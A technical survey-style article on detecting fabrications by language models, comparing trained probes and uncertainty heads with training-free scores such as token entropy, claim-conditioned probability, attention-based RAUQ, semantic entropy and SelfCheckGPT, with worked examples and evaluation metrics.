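# Trained uncertainty heads and training-free uncertainty signals for detecting fabrications by language models

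## Fabrications, and the signals a language model exposes

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its output is fluent and often right, but it sometimes contains false or unsupported names, dates, citations or claims, written in the same confident tone as the rest. These are fabrications. Most research papers call them hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

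One way to catch fabrications is to check every statement against outside evidence, but this takes a lot of time and computation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to another model. Other detectors need less computation because they use only the model that wrote the text. Some are training-free signals, which are uncertainty scores computed from the model's outputs or internals without first fitting a detector to labelled examples. Others are trained heads, which are small auxiliary classifiers fitted to the model's internal signals using examples labelled true or false.

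### One false answer, step by step

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They requested the day and month, and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

To produce 03-07, the software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises the vectors in turn. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B, a model common in this research, has 80 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 8,192 numbers. Each layer also adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and the attention weights determine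 how much comes from each. For the birthday question, the relevant weights are those that determine how much the last token, where the answer will begin, draws on Kalai's name.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), building on work by Geva and colleagues, describes three rough stages in recalling a fact correctly. Early layers gather attributes of the subject in the hidden states of its name, attention in the middle layers carries those attributes to the last token, and upper layers extract the one the question asks for. For wrong answers that depended little on the subject's name, the paper found that the name's hidden states were smaller, by about 5% in the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) also found directions in a model's internal representations that track whether the model can recall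 facts about an entity. Kalai and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 through its app, which shows only text, so we can only guess what happened inside the model when it produced this answer.

At the top of the stack, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Suppose, with invented figures, that "03" gets a probability of 0.05 and the other days of the month are close behind. Token entropy measures this spread:

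$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If all 31 days were equally likely, the entropy would be 3.4. If one day had a probability of 0.99 and the others shared the remainder, it would be about 0.09. The software appends "03" and repeats the process. The hyphen gets a probability near 1 because the question fixed the format, and then the month is uncertain again. The answer therefore contains two guesses, the day and the month, and a near-certain hyphen that is unrelated to the birthday. If the user asks again, the model may produce 15-06 instead. That disagreement is also a signal, and detecting it requires only the text.

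Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to fabricate on at least 20% of birthdays before any later training. Later training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance, as an exam does when wrong answers carry no penalty. All of these detectors rely on the hope that, if fabrications come from guessing, the uncertainty behind the guess produces a detectable signal.

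### Three kinds of error under one name

The birthday is a false claim about the world. A model can also contradict a document that the user supplied, or reason badly from correct premises, and papers call all of these hallucinations. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, separate errors of factuality from errors of faithfulness, which include departures from instructions, supplied context and logic. Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium* that a statement may be true but absent from the source it should rest on, or faithful to a source that is wrong. There is no obvious reason why a signal of missing knowledge would also detect a misread paragraph.

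The studies that compare trained heads with training-free signals mostly label errors about the world. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet use web search to label each name, date or citation as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information, and counted the last two as fabricated. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge claims in model-written texts about people, cities, films, books and other subjects. Cheang and colleagues compared answers with the Wikidata database.

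Other collections include more kinds of error. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests detectors on sets of factual questions and on RAGTruth, where human annotators judged whether answers stayed faithful to retrieved passages. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) pools 17 datasets and gives the same label to wrong trivia answers, unfaithful summaries, arithmetic errors, broken code and invalid tool calls. Obeso and colleagues also tested their detectors on mathematics problems, but they say the method does not explicitly target faulty reasoning or contradictions of a source.

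### What a detector reads, and whether anyone trained it

It is easy to run together two facts about a detector: which signals it reads, and whether anyone fitted it to labelled examples.

Output signals are the text and the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Internal signals are hidden states and attention weights. Some commercial services return token probabilities, but reading internal signals generally requires running the model oneself. Li and colleagues call the levels of access black-box (text only), gray-box (text and probabilities) and white-box (internal signals). Belikova and Rykov classify token probabilities as white-box, so the same label can mean different things in different papers.

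Training is a separate matter. The simplest trained head is a linear probe, a weighted sum of one hidden state passed through a logistic function:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $p$ is the estimated probability of a fabrication, and researchers fit the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ to the labels. A method called INSIDE scores hidden states without labels, by sampling several answers and measuring how widely their hidden states scatter. A detector can also be trained without hidden states. *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) introduces LARS, a small transformer trained on labelled answers. Its only inputs are the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities.

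| | Training-free | Trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Output signals** | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | LARS (Yaldiz and colleagues) |
| **Internal signals** | INSIDE: scatter of hidden states across sampled answers | Linear probe on a hidden state (Obeso and colleagues) |

Some detectors fit more than one category. UHead, the transformer-based trained head of Shelmanov and colleagues, uses both attention weights and token probabilities. Semantic entropy probes are trained, but to predict semantic entropy (entropy over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning) rather than truth labels.

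Published studies usually compare token probabilities or entropy with a probe trained on hidden states. The probe differs in both its input and its use of labels, so when it performs better, it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the hidden states or the labels.

### Responses, claims, entities and tokens

Kalai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's dissertation. It output "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (CMU, 2002). The title and the year are wrong.

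A response-level detector gives the whole answer one score. A claim-level detector scores each atomic claim after another model has split the text into claims (for example, that the dissertation dates from 2002, that it comes from CMU, and that it has a given title). An entity-level detector scores the stretches of the original text that name something, such as "2002" and "CMU". A token-level detector scores every token. Belikova and Rykov observe that fine scores can usually be combined into coarse ones, but a single score for a response cannot locate the error inside it. Obeso and colleagues, for example, score an entity by its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" the final "02" may be the only part that is wrong.

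Entities have boundaries in the text, so a detector can flag one while the model is still writing, whereas a claim needs a finished sentence and a separate step to extract it. But many errors are in the relation between entities. For example, a sentence that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is false but contains no invented entity. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their labelling procedure sometimes marks a longer phrase to get around it.

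### Three ways to score a detector

A model's answers might contain ten dates, two of them fabricated. If we sort the dates by a detector's score, with the most suspicious first, the fabricated ones might rank first and fourth.

AUROC is the chance that a random fabrication scores higher than a random true item. Two fabricated and eight true dates make 16 pairs of one fabricated and one true date. The fabrication in place 1 outranks all eight true dates and the one in place 4 outranks six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5. Some papers call this measure AUC.

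PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabrications, and recall is the share of fabrications that the detector flags. Going down the list, precision is 1/1 at the first fabrication and 2/4 at the second. A common way to estimate the area is to average these values, which gives 0.75. On a large dataset, guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of fabrications, which is 0.2 in this list.

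Recall at 10% false positives is the share of fabrications caught when the threshold flags at most 10% of true items. With only eight true dates, a single false positive would make the rate 12.5%, so the threshold can flag only the date in place 1. This catches one of the two fabrications, for a recall of 0.5.

Suppose each true date is replaced by ten true dates with the same score, so that fabrications are rarer but the detector is unchanged. AUROC is still 0.875, and recall at 10% false positives is still 0.5. PR-AUC falls to about 0.55, because 20 true dates now rank above the second fabrication and precision there is 2/22. Hussain and Kantarcioglu prefer AUROC partly because it does not depend on the balance of the data, which helps when comparing detectors across datasets. A person who has to read the flags may care more about PR-AUC.

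This is why a PR-AUC of 0.40 can be a good result. In the test on books by Shelmanov and colleagues, about 11% of claims were false, so random scores would have a PR-AUC of about 0.11. Average token entropy scored 0.17 and UHead scored 0.40. Among 1,000 such claims, about 110 would be false. If UHead caught half of them at a precision of 0.40, it would flag about 137 claims, of which about 55 would be false. The same number of flags placed at random would catch about 15 false claims. Even so, three in five of UHead's flags would fall on true claims. On biographies, where 29% of claims were false, UHead scored 0.66, which is higher but a smaller multiple of chance.

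AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. At a 10% false positive rate, however, its recall was 0.65, so it missed over a third of the fabricated entities while wrongly flagging one in ten true ones. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 and a recall of 0.30 at the same false positive rate.

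### Where the disagreement lies

One position is that training-free signals suffice. They need no labels, and Kang and colleagues describe them as generally more robust to data shift because they cannot overfit to a training set. They can be very strong on short factual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94 for token entropy and 0.92 for their linear probe.

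Others hold that trained heads are needed. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) cites the limited accuracy of training-free methods as its reason for studying supervised probes. Results on longer text support this view. On long medical answers from the same Llama-3.1-8B, entropy dropped to 0.67 while the linear probe stayed at 0.86. *HalluWord* (2026), a benchmark for finding fabricated words in the output of models that process images and text, reports an average score of 91.2 for linear probes and 74.7 for token entropy. This setting favours probes, because a separate one was trained on each model's own labelled responses. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) moved probes from controlled benchmarks to open-ended writing and found that they can remain competitive with training-free estimators, but that their performance varies across settings.

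LARS complicates the case for using a model's internal states, because it gets at least some of the benefit of training without them. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.748, while LARS, which uses the same probabilities and the text, reached 0.872.

A more pessimistic view is that both approaches miss the same errors. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text, so a model may wrongly complete a sentence about Obama's birthplace with Chicago. Cheang and colleagues argue that it does so through much the same internal process it uses to recall a true fact. Such errors may well be confident errors, meaning false answers that the model gives high probability and repeats when resampled. On LLaMA-3-8B, the detection methods that Cheang and colleagues tested had AUROCs of roughly 0.48 to 0.69 on errors driven by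 such associations, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. The association-driven errors made up 16% of the model's wrong answers in their data. Trained heads could therefore be clearly better than training-free signals on most fabrications and still offer little help with these.

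## The case for reading uncertainty from a single answer

The detectors that need the least computation calculate a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens as it writes. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that this adds no delay or cost beyond generating the answer. Because the score needs no labels and isn't tied to a training domain, a developer can apply it to a new model on the day of its release. The main practical obstacle is that many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities.

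### Sequence probability, perplexity and entropy

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The sequence probability is their product:

$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}_{<t})=0.9\times0.8\times0.3=0.216$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the prompt, $\mathbf{y}$ is the answer and $T$ is its length in tokens. Detectors usually take the negative logarithm, 1.53 in this case, so that a higher score means more uncertainty.

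Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long answers look uncertain even when no single part of them is. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each also have a sequence probability of about 0.21. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the negative logarithms first:

$$\mathrm{PP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}_{<t})\right)=\exp(0.51)=1.67$$

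The thirty-token answer has a perplexity of only 1.05. But averaging can hide an improbable token. If three tokens with a probability of 0.99 each follow the original three, perplexity falls from 1.67 to 1.30, although the token at 0.3 is still there.

Mean token entropy averages the entropy at each position, so it also requires the probabilities of the tokens the model did not pick. If the remaining probability at each position belongs to a single alternative, the three entropies are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.61, with a mean of 0.48. If the remaining 0.7 at the third position is spread evenly over seven tokens, the entropy there is 1.97 and the mean is 0.93. Sequence probability and perplexity are the same in both cases. A detector can also use the highest entropy in a claim instead of the mean. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) found in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models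 via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that the maximum worked noticeably better, which makes sense if one wrong word is enough to make a claim false.

### Why one answer might be enough

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) argues that whether a single answer can show how uncertain a model is depends on how one defines uncertainty, even though uncertainty concerns all the answers the model could have given. The paper starts from a scoring rule, which penalizes a prediction according to what actually happens. It defines uncertainty as the average penalty the model's own distribution would incur if answers were drawn from that distribution.

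Under the logarithmic rule, this average is the entropy over all possible answers. Vocabularies contain over a hundred thousand tokens and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so one can only estimate this entropy by sampling. The zero-one rule asks only whether the outcome is the most likely answer. Under that rule the average penalty is

$$1-\max_{\mathbf{y}}\,p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$$

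which depends on one answer. Finding the most likely answer exactly is still too expensive, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding, in which the software picks the most probable token at every step. They use the plain sequence probability of that answer and advise against dividing by length.

The argument leaves out the second term in the full definition, which measures uncertainty about whether the model's parameters are right. Most sampling methods drop this term, and Aichberger and colleagues do too because it is so hard to estimate. The remaining term measures how spread out this model's answers are. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that it can be low for a false answer, particularly when the training data were consistently wrong.

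The negative log-probability of a model's most likely answer does well as an uncertainty score in some comparisons. In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) tested five open models on three sets of short factual questions. This score had an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.646 for its length-normalised version and 0.618 for semantic entropy, which used ten sampled answers. Their own score reached 0.739, but it also uses ten answers. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference passed a threshold, which is a crude test, so I would not put much weight on small differences.

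### Uncertainty about wording

The main objection to all of these scores is that they measure the probability of particular words rather than whether the claim is true. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of an actress that mentions "films such as" *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. Any of the films could come first, so each has a fairly low probability of doing so, and the entropy is high even though the list is correct.

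Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty at each word. The model may split its probability between different kinds of claim, such as the year someone graduated and the subject they studied; between ways of expressing the same thing, such as "art" and "painting"; or between rival facts, such as "painting" and "acting". Only the last suggests a fabrication, and their method, Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), tries to remove the other two.

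CCP takes the ten most probable alternatives to each word and substitutes each one into the claim. A second, much smaller model then compares the new text with the original. This is a natural language inference model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same meaning. A contradiction counts as a rival fact, and a neutral alternative counts as a different kind of claim, which the score ignores. Suppose a model writes "She graduated in painting", with these invented probabilities for the last word:

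| Candidate word | Probability | Compared with "painting" | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.3 | the original word | same meaning |
| art | 0.2 | entails | same meaning |
| acting | 0.1 | contradicts | rival fact |
| 1994 | 0.4 | neutral | ignored |

The score for the word is the share of the relevant probability that supports the original meaning:

$$\mathrm{CCP}=\frac{0.3+0.2}{0.3+0.2+0.1}=0.83$$

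The raw probability of "painting" was only 0.3, but most of the uncertainty was about what to mention and how to phrase it. If the alternatives had been "acting" at 0.4 and "sculpture" at 0.3, CCP would also have been 0.3. CCP automatically gives function words such as "in" a score of 1. It scores a whole claim by multiplying the scores of the claim's words and subtracting the product from 1.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability (CCP) on biographies of famous people, using an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia to label the claims. With the model Jais 13B, CCP had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for sequence probability. Both scores were lower with GPT-3.5-turbo, at 0.58 and 0.54, possibly because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token. On 100 claims that people had labelled by hand, CCP reached 0.78 and the fact-checker itself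 reached 0.72. This result is striking because CCP uses no outside evidence, but the sample is small. All of the methods became less accurate further into a text.

The second model makes CCP slower. Fadeeva and colleagues measured 3% to 8% extra running time, excluding the time needed to split the text into claims. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) measured 46% on a graphics processor for the settings that worked well, using different models and hardware. Their paper *Kernel Token Contradiction* replaces CCP's inference model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens that can replace each other in a sentence, such as "699" and "499" in a price, tend to have the same neighbours, so the method treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so probability split between them hardly raises the uncertainty score. The method adds only 5.6% to the running time on an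 ordinary processor. CCP had a slightly higher AUROC, but the new method was more precise on the claims it ranked as most suspicious, with an average precision of 78% over the first 20% of recall, compared with 69% for CCP.

The results also suggest that wording adds noise, as the objection holds, but that the entropy of the candidate tokens alone captures most of the signal on these data. Entropy alone had a PR-AUC of 0.452, compared with 0.476 at the best setting when the contradiction statistics were included.

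### Adding attention weights

Token probabilities can also mislead because a model that has written a wrong name may give a high probability to whatever would normally follow that name. The later tokens then look certain even though they depend on a guess.

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) describe a possible sign of fabrication in a model's attention weights. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which each compute a set of attention weights. These heads are part of the language model and are unrelated to trained uncertainty heads. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, Llama-3.1-8B gave an answer containing "falcon", but the reference answer is gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 put a lot of weight on the preceding token throughout the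 answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Vazhentsev and colleagues found similar drops in other models and tasks. They suggest that a model relies more on general patterns in text and less on the immediate context when it fabricates.

Their method, RAUQ, selects one attention head per layer without using labels: the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token across the answer. It then computes a confidence for each token in turn. The first token's confidence is its probability. For later tokens,

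$$c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. Because $c_{i-1}$ is in the formula, low confidence in one token reduces confidence in the next.

For the earlier probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with $\alpha=0.2$ and attention of 0.6 at both the second and third tokens, the confidences are 0.90, 0.59 and 0.34. If the attention drops to 0.1 at the third token, the last confidence is only 0.11. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of the confidences, which gives 0.57 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. It repeats this for the layers in the middle third of the model and keeps the highest score.

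Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on nine models and 12 datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translation. They mainly measured how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves the average quality of the rest. RAUQ was best or second best on average for each task, though perplexity and an older attention score each did best on summarisation for one model. RAUQ increased the time per answer from 1.16 to 1.17 seconds, or 0.3% by their calculation, while the sampling methods they tested added over 400%. Trained detectors were slightly better than RAUQ on the kind of data they had been trained on and much worse on other data.

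It is less clear how much of this comes from attention. For Llama-3.1-8B, the older attention score averaged 0.069 on the main measure. Ignoring the prompt's tokens raised this to 0.101, and selecting heads raised it to 0.144. The complete method, which also includes token probabilities and passes uncertainty forward, scored 0.413. For chat models, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replace the probability with a confidence based on entropy, which makes RAUQ mostly an entropy score with a small correction from attention. They chose $\alpha$ for the base models using a small set of examples from Llama-3.1-8B, so the method has one number tuned on data, though this is far less than a trained head needs.

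### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown its own claim and asked whether the claim is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It avoids the problem of wording, since the answer has a fixed form and the probability concerns the claim as a whole. However, it requires running the model a second time, so it takes more computation than the other scores.

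Fadeeva and colleagues found its performance uneven. On English biographies, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.61, usually below that of sequence probability. But on Chinese biographies from Yi 6B it reached 0.63, close to CCP's 0.64, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it had the best PR-AUC of any method. These models are now old, and stronger ones may judge their own claims better.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as a user's. If this is right, P(True) might be more useful when the claim is presented as the user's.

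### Comparing entropy with reference answers

Averages discard how entropy varies within an answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that the whole distribution matters. They compared the token entropies of correct and fabricated answers from ten models on eight question-answering datasets. In all 80 combinations of model and dataset, the two distributions still differed in shape after they removed the difference in means. But with so many tokens, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, and before they removed the difference in means, the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions was typically only 0.10.

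Their detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score, first needs a set of answers that a person or another model has judged correct. It pools the token entropies from these answers into a reference distribution, $F_0$, where $F_0(h)$ is the share of reference tokens with entropy no higher than $h$. For a new answer it looks up two values, the mean and the maximum entropy, and combines them:

$$\mathrm{CES}=\sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

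If the mean is higher than 70% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 95%, the score is 0.82. Despite the paper's title, the detector does not compare the new answer's whole distribution with the reference. Villani and colleagues say that the standard test for that comparison can perform poorly on short answers.

This blurs the line between training-free signals and trained heads, because there are no weights to fit but the scores depend on reference answers that someone has to label. In practice the labels hardly matter. Villani and colleagues also built $F_0$ from all answers without labels, and AUROC was almost identical, at 0.694 without labels and 0.693 with them for Llama-3-8B on the CoQA dataset. This is not very surprising, because $F_0$ always increases with entropy, so changing it can only alter the balance between the mean and the maximum. The unlabelled version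 fits the definition of a training-free signal, although it still needs a batch of reference answers.

The improvement over simpler scores is small. On the same model, perplexity scored 0.686 on CoQA and beat the new score on TriviaQA, 0.727 to 0.719. These gaps are well within the reported error. Villani and colleagues also built the reference distribution from the same 500 answers on which they measured AUROC, so the results do not show how well a reference set works on new answers. The score has the practical advantage of always lying between 0 and 1, and it did about as well as methods that sample several answers.

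### Finding the wrong entity in a biography

Most of these results concern short answers or whole claims. Yeh and colleagues asked whether uncertainty scores can find the fabricated entities within a long text. Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units, of which 15% are fabricated. They calculated scores with 17 open models. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

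| Score | What it adds to token probabilities | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | nothing | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Token entropy | the spread over other tokens | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| CCP | a test for rival facts | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| SAR | more weight for words that change the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Focus | keywords only, with uncertainty passed forward through attention | 0.78 | 0.40 |

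Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.15, so the two simplest scores were barely useful. At its best threshold, negative log-probability caught 74% of the fabricated entities, but only 18% of its flags were correct. Focus was the best method across all the model families. A larger model rarely made much difference.

Part of the problem is that a model tends to be more uncertain early in a sentence, when many continuations are possible, than at the end, when the earlier words have narrowed the options. Fabrications follow the opposite pattern, with only 9% of the first six words in a sentence fabricated, compared with 36% of the last six. Focus partly corrects for this by passing uncertainty forward, as RAUQ does, though Yeh and colleagues found that Focus also penalised some correct entities late in the sentence.

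This test has a serious problem as evidence against the simple scores, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies and other models supplied the probabilities. The scores therefore measure how improbable ChatGPT's text is under Llama or Qwen, not how uncertain ChatGPT was when writing it. This makes HalluEntity better evidence about checking one model's text with another than about a model's own uncertainty. Fadeeva and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for the same design, saying that it biases the evaluation. When they scored English biographies with the probabilities of the models that wrote them, CCP's AUROC was 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.57 in HalluEntity. The two tests also differ in what they label, so this comparison does not show exactly how much the mismatch matters.

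### Does post-training distort the probabilities?

All of these methods depend on the model's probabilities being informative about whether its answers are correct. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.7 are correct. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Researchers have long worried that this post-training damages calibration.

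Recent work mostly supports the worry that post-training can harm calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on question answering, grouping answers by meaning so that wording would not matter. Base models were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, except when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Post-training could make models overconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the base model was well calibrated, while the chat model's answers depended more on the question's wording.

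*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested the effect more directly by asking models to produce random outputs with specified probabilities. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, the distance between the target and actual distributions in one run was 0.16 to 0.22 for three base models and 0.33 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. In another model family, OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training. Further training on text without instructions did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause, because one of the three instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B, was reportedly trained without it.

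The damage does not seem inevitable, however. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as a reward and improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format is partly responsible, since earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format.

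A poorly calibrated score can still help find fabrications. If post-training turned every probability of 0.5 into 0.8 and every 0.8 into 0.95, the probabilities would be too high, but the answers would stay in the same order and AUROC would not change. The danger is that post-training pushes the probabilities of both true and false answers close to 1, but this does not seem to have happened completely. In the tests by Villani and colleagues, perplexity for the chat model GPT-4o-mini had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.75, which is modest but well above chance.

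Calibration matters more when a developer has to choose a threshold. A rule such as "flag every claim below 0.5" may work for a base model but miss most fabrications in its chat version. Fadeeva and colleagues set their threshold on a validation set, and anyone who wants a known false-alarm rate will need to do something similar. Developers will therefore usually need some labeled data to use a score, even if computing it requires none.

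## The case for sampling several answers and comparing their meaning

Claim-conditioned probability removes differences of wording one token at a time. A more direct approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers mean the same thing. If the model can recall the fact, its answers should agree even when the words differ, whereas guesses should disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the best-known score of this kind, semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) developed it further and reported its main test.

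### Semantic entropy step by step

One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, although the instructions were identical.

To score such a question, the software first samples ten answers at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude the least probable tokens at each step.

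The software then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" A second model checks for entailment. The software takes the answers in turn, compares each one with the first member of every group, and starts a new group if none matches.

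Next, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If the token probabilities are unavailable, it uses the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy and found that it works about as well. The last step is to take the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\ln P(c)$$

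Suppose six of the ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names some other protein. The discrete score is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If no two of the ten answers used exactly the same words, an entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. Grouping by meaning removes the part of this that comes from phrasing.

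The score of 0.90 applies to the question, so it is the same whether the user sees G12C or G12D. A high score is a warning that the model's answer is arbitrary, but the answer shown may still be right. Farquhar and colleagues generate a separate answer at a temperature of 0.1 and mark that one right or wrong.

Now suppose all ten answers say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. They form one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

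### The test in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld any source passages, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. The models answered in single sentences, and GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference.

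Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. P(True) scored 0.698, even though its prompt contained the sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. A linear probe on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

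This is good evidence that meaning matters more than wording in full-sentence answers. It is weaker evidence against trained heads, because the study used only one simple probe and set aside only 400 training questions per dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors learned from false training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic reasoning failures. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

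The test counted every kind of wrong answer, not only confabulations, so Farquhar and colleagues describe 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because a probe can learn to spot other kinds and still did worse than their method. That inference depends on the probe being a good one, and a probe with more training data might have led to a different conclusion.

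*Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues more broadly that most uncertainty methods for language models are really clustering algorithms, which measure whether a model's answers are consistent but not whether they are correct. This accurately describes semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues would hardly dispute it. How serious a defect it is depends on how many fabrications a model repeats consistently when sampled again, which varies between models and subjects.

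### SelfCheckGPT

Discrete semantic entropy needs only text, but standard semantic entropy also uses token probabilities, so Li and colleagues class it as gray-box. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed an earlier method, SelfCheckGPT, to use only text so that it could check models such as ChatGPT, which did not reveal their probabilities.

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of the response that the user will see by checking it against 20 more responses sampled from the same prompt. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of doing this. The most accurate one prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the score is the average, so a sentence that 14 of the 20 samples don't support scores 0.70. Another variant uses a natural language inference model to estimate how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence. The variant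 that needs the least compute only counts words, and gives a sentence a high score if it contains a word that rarely appears in the samples.

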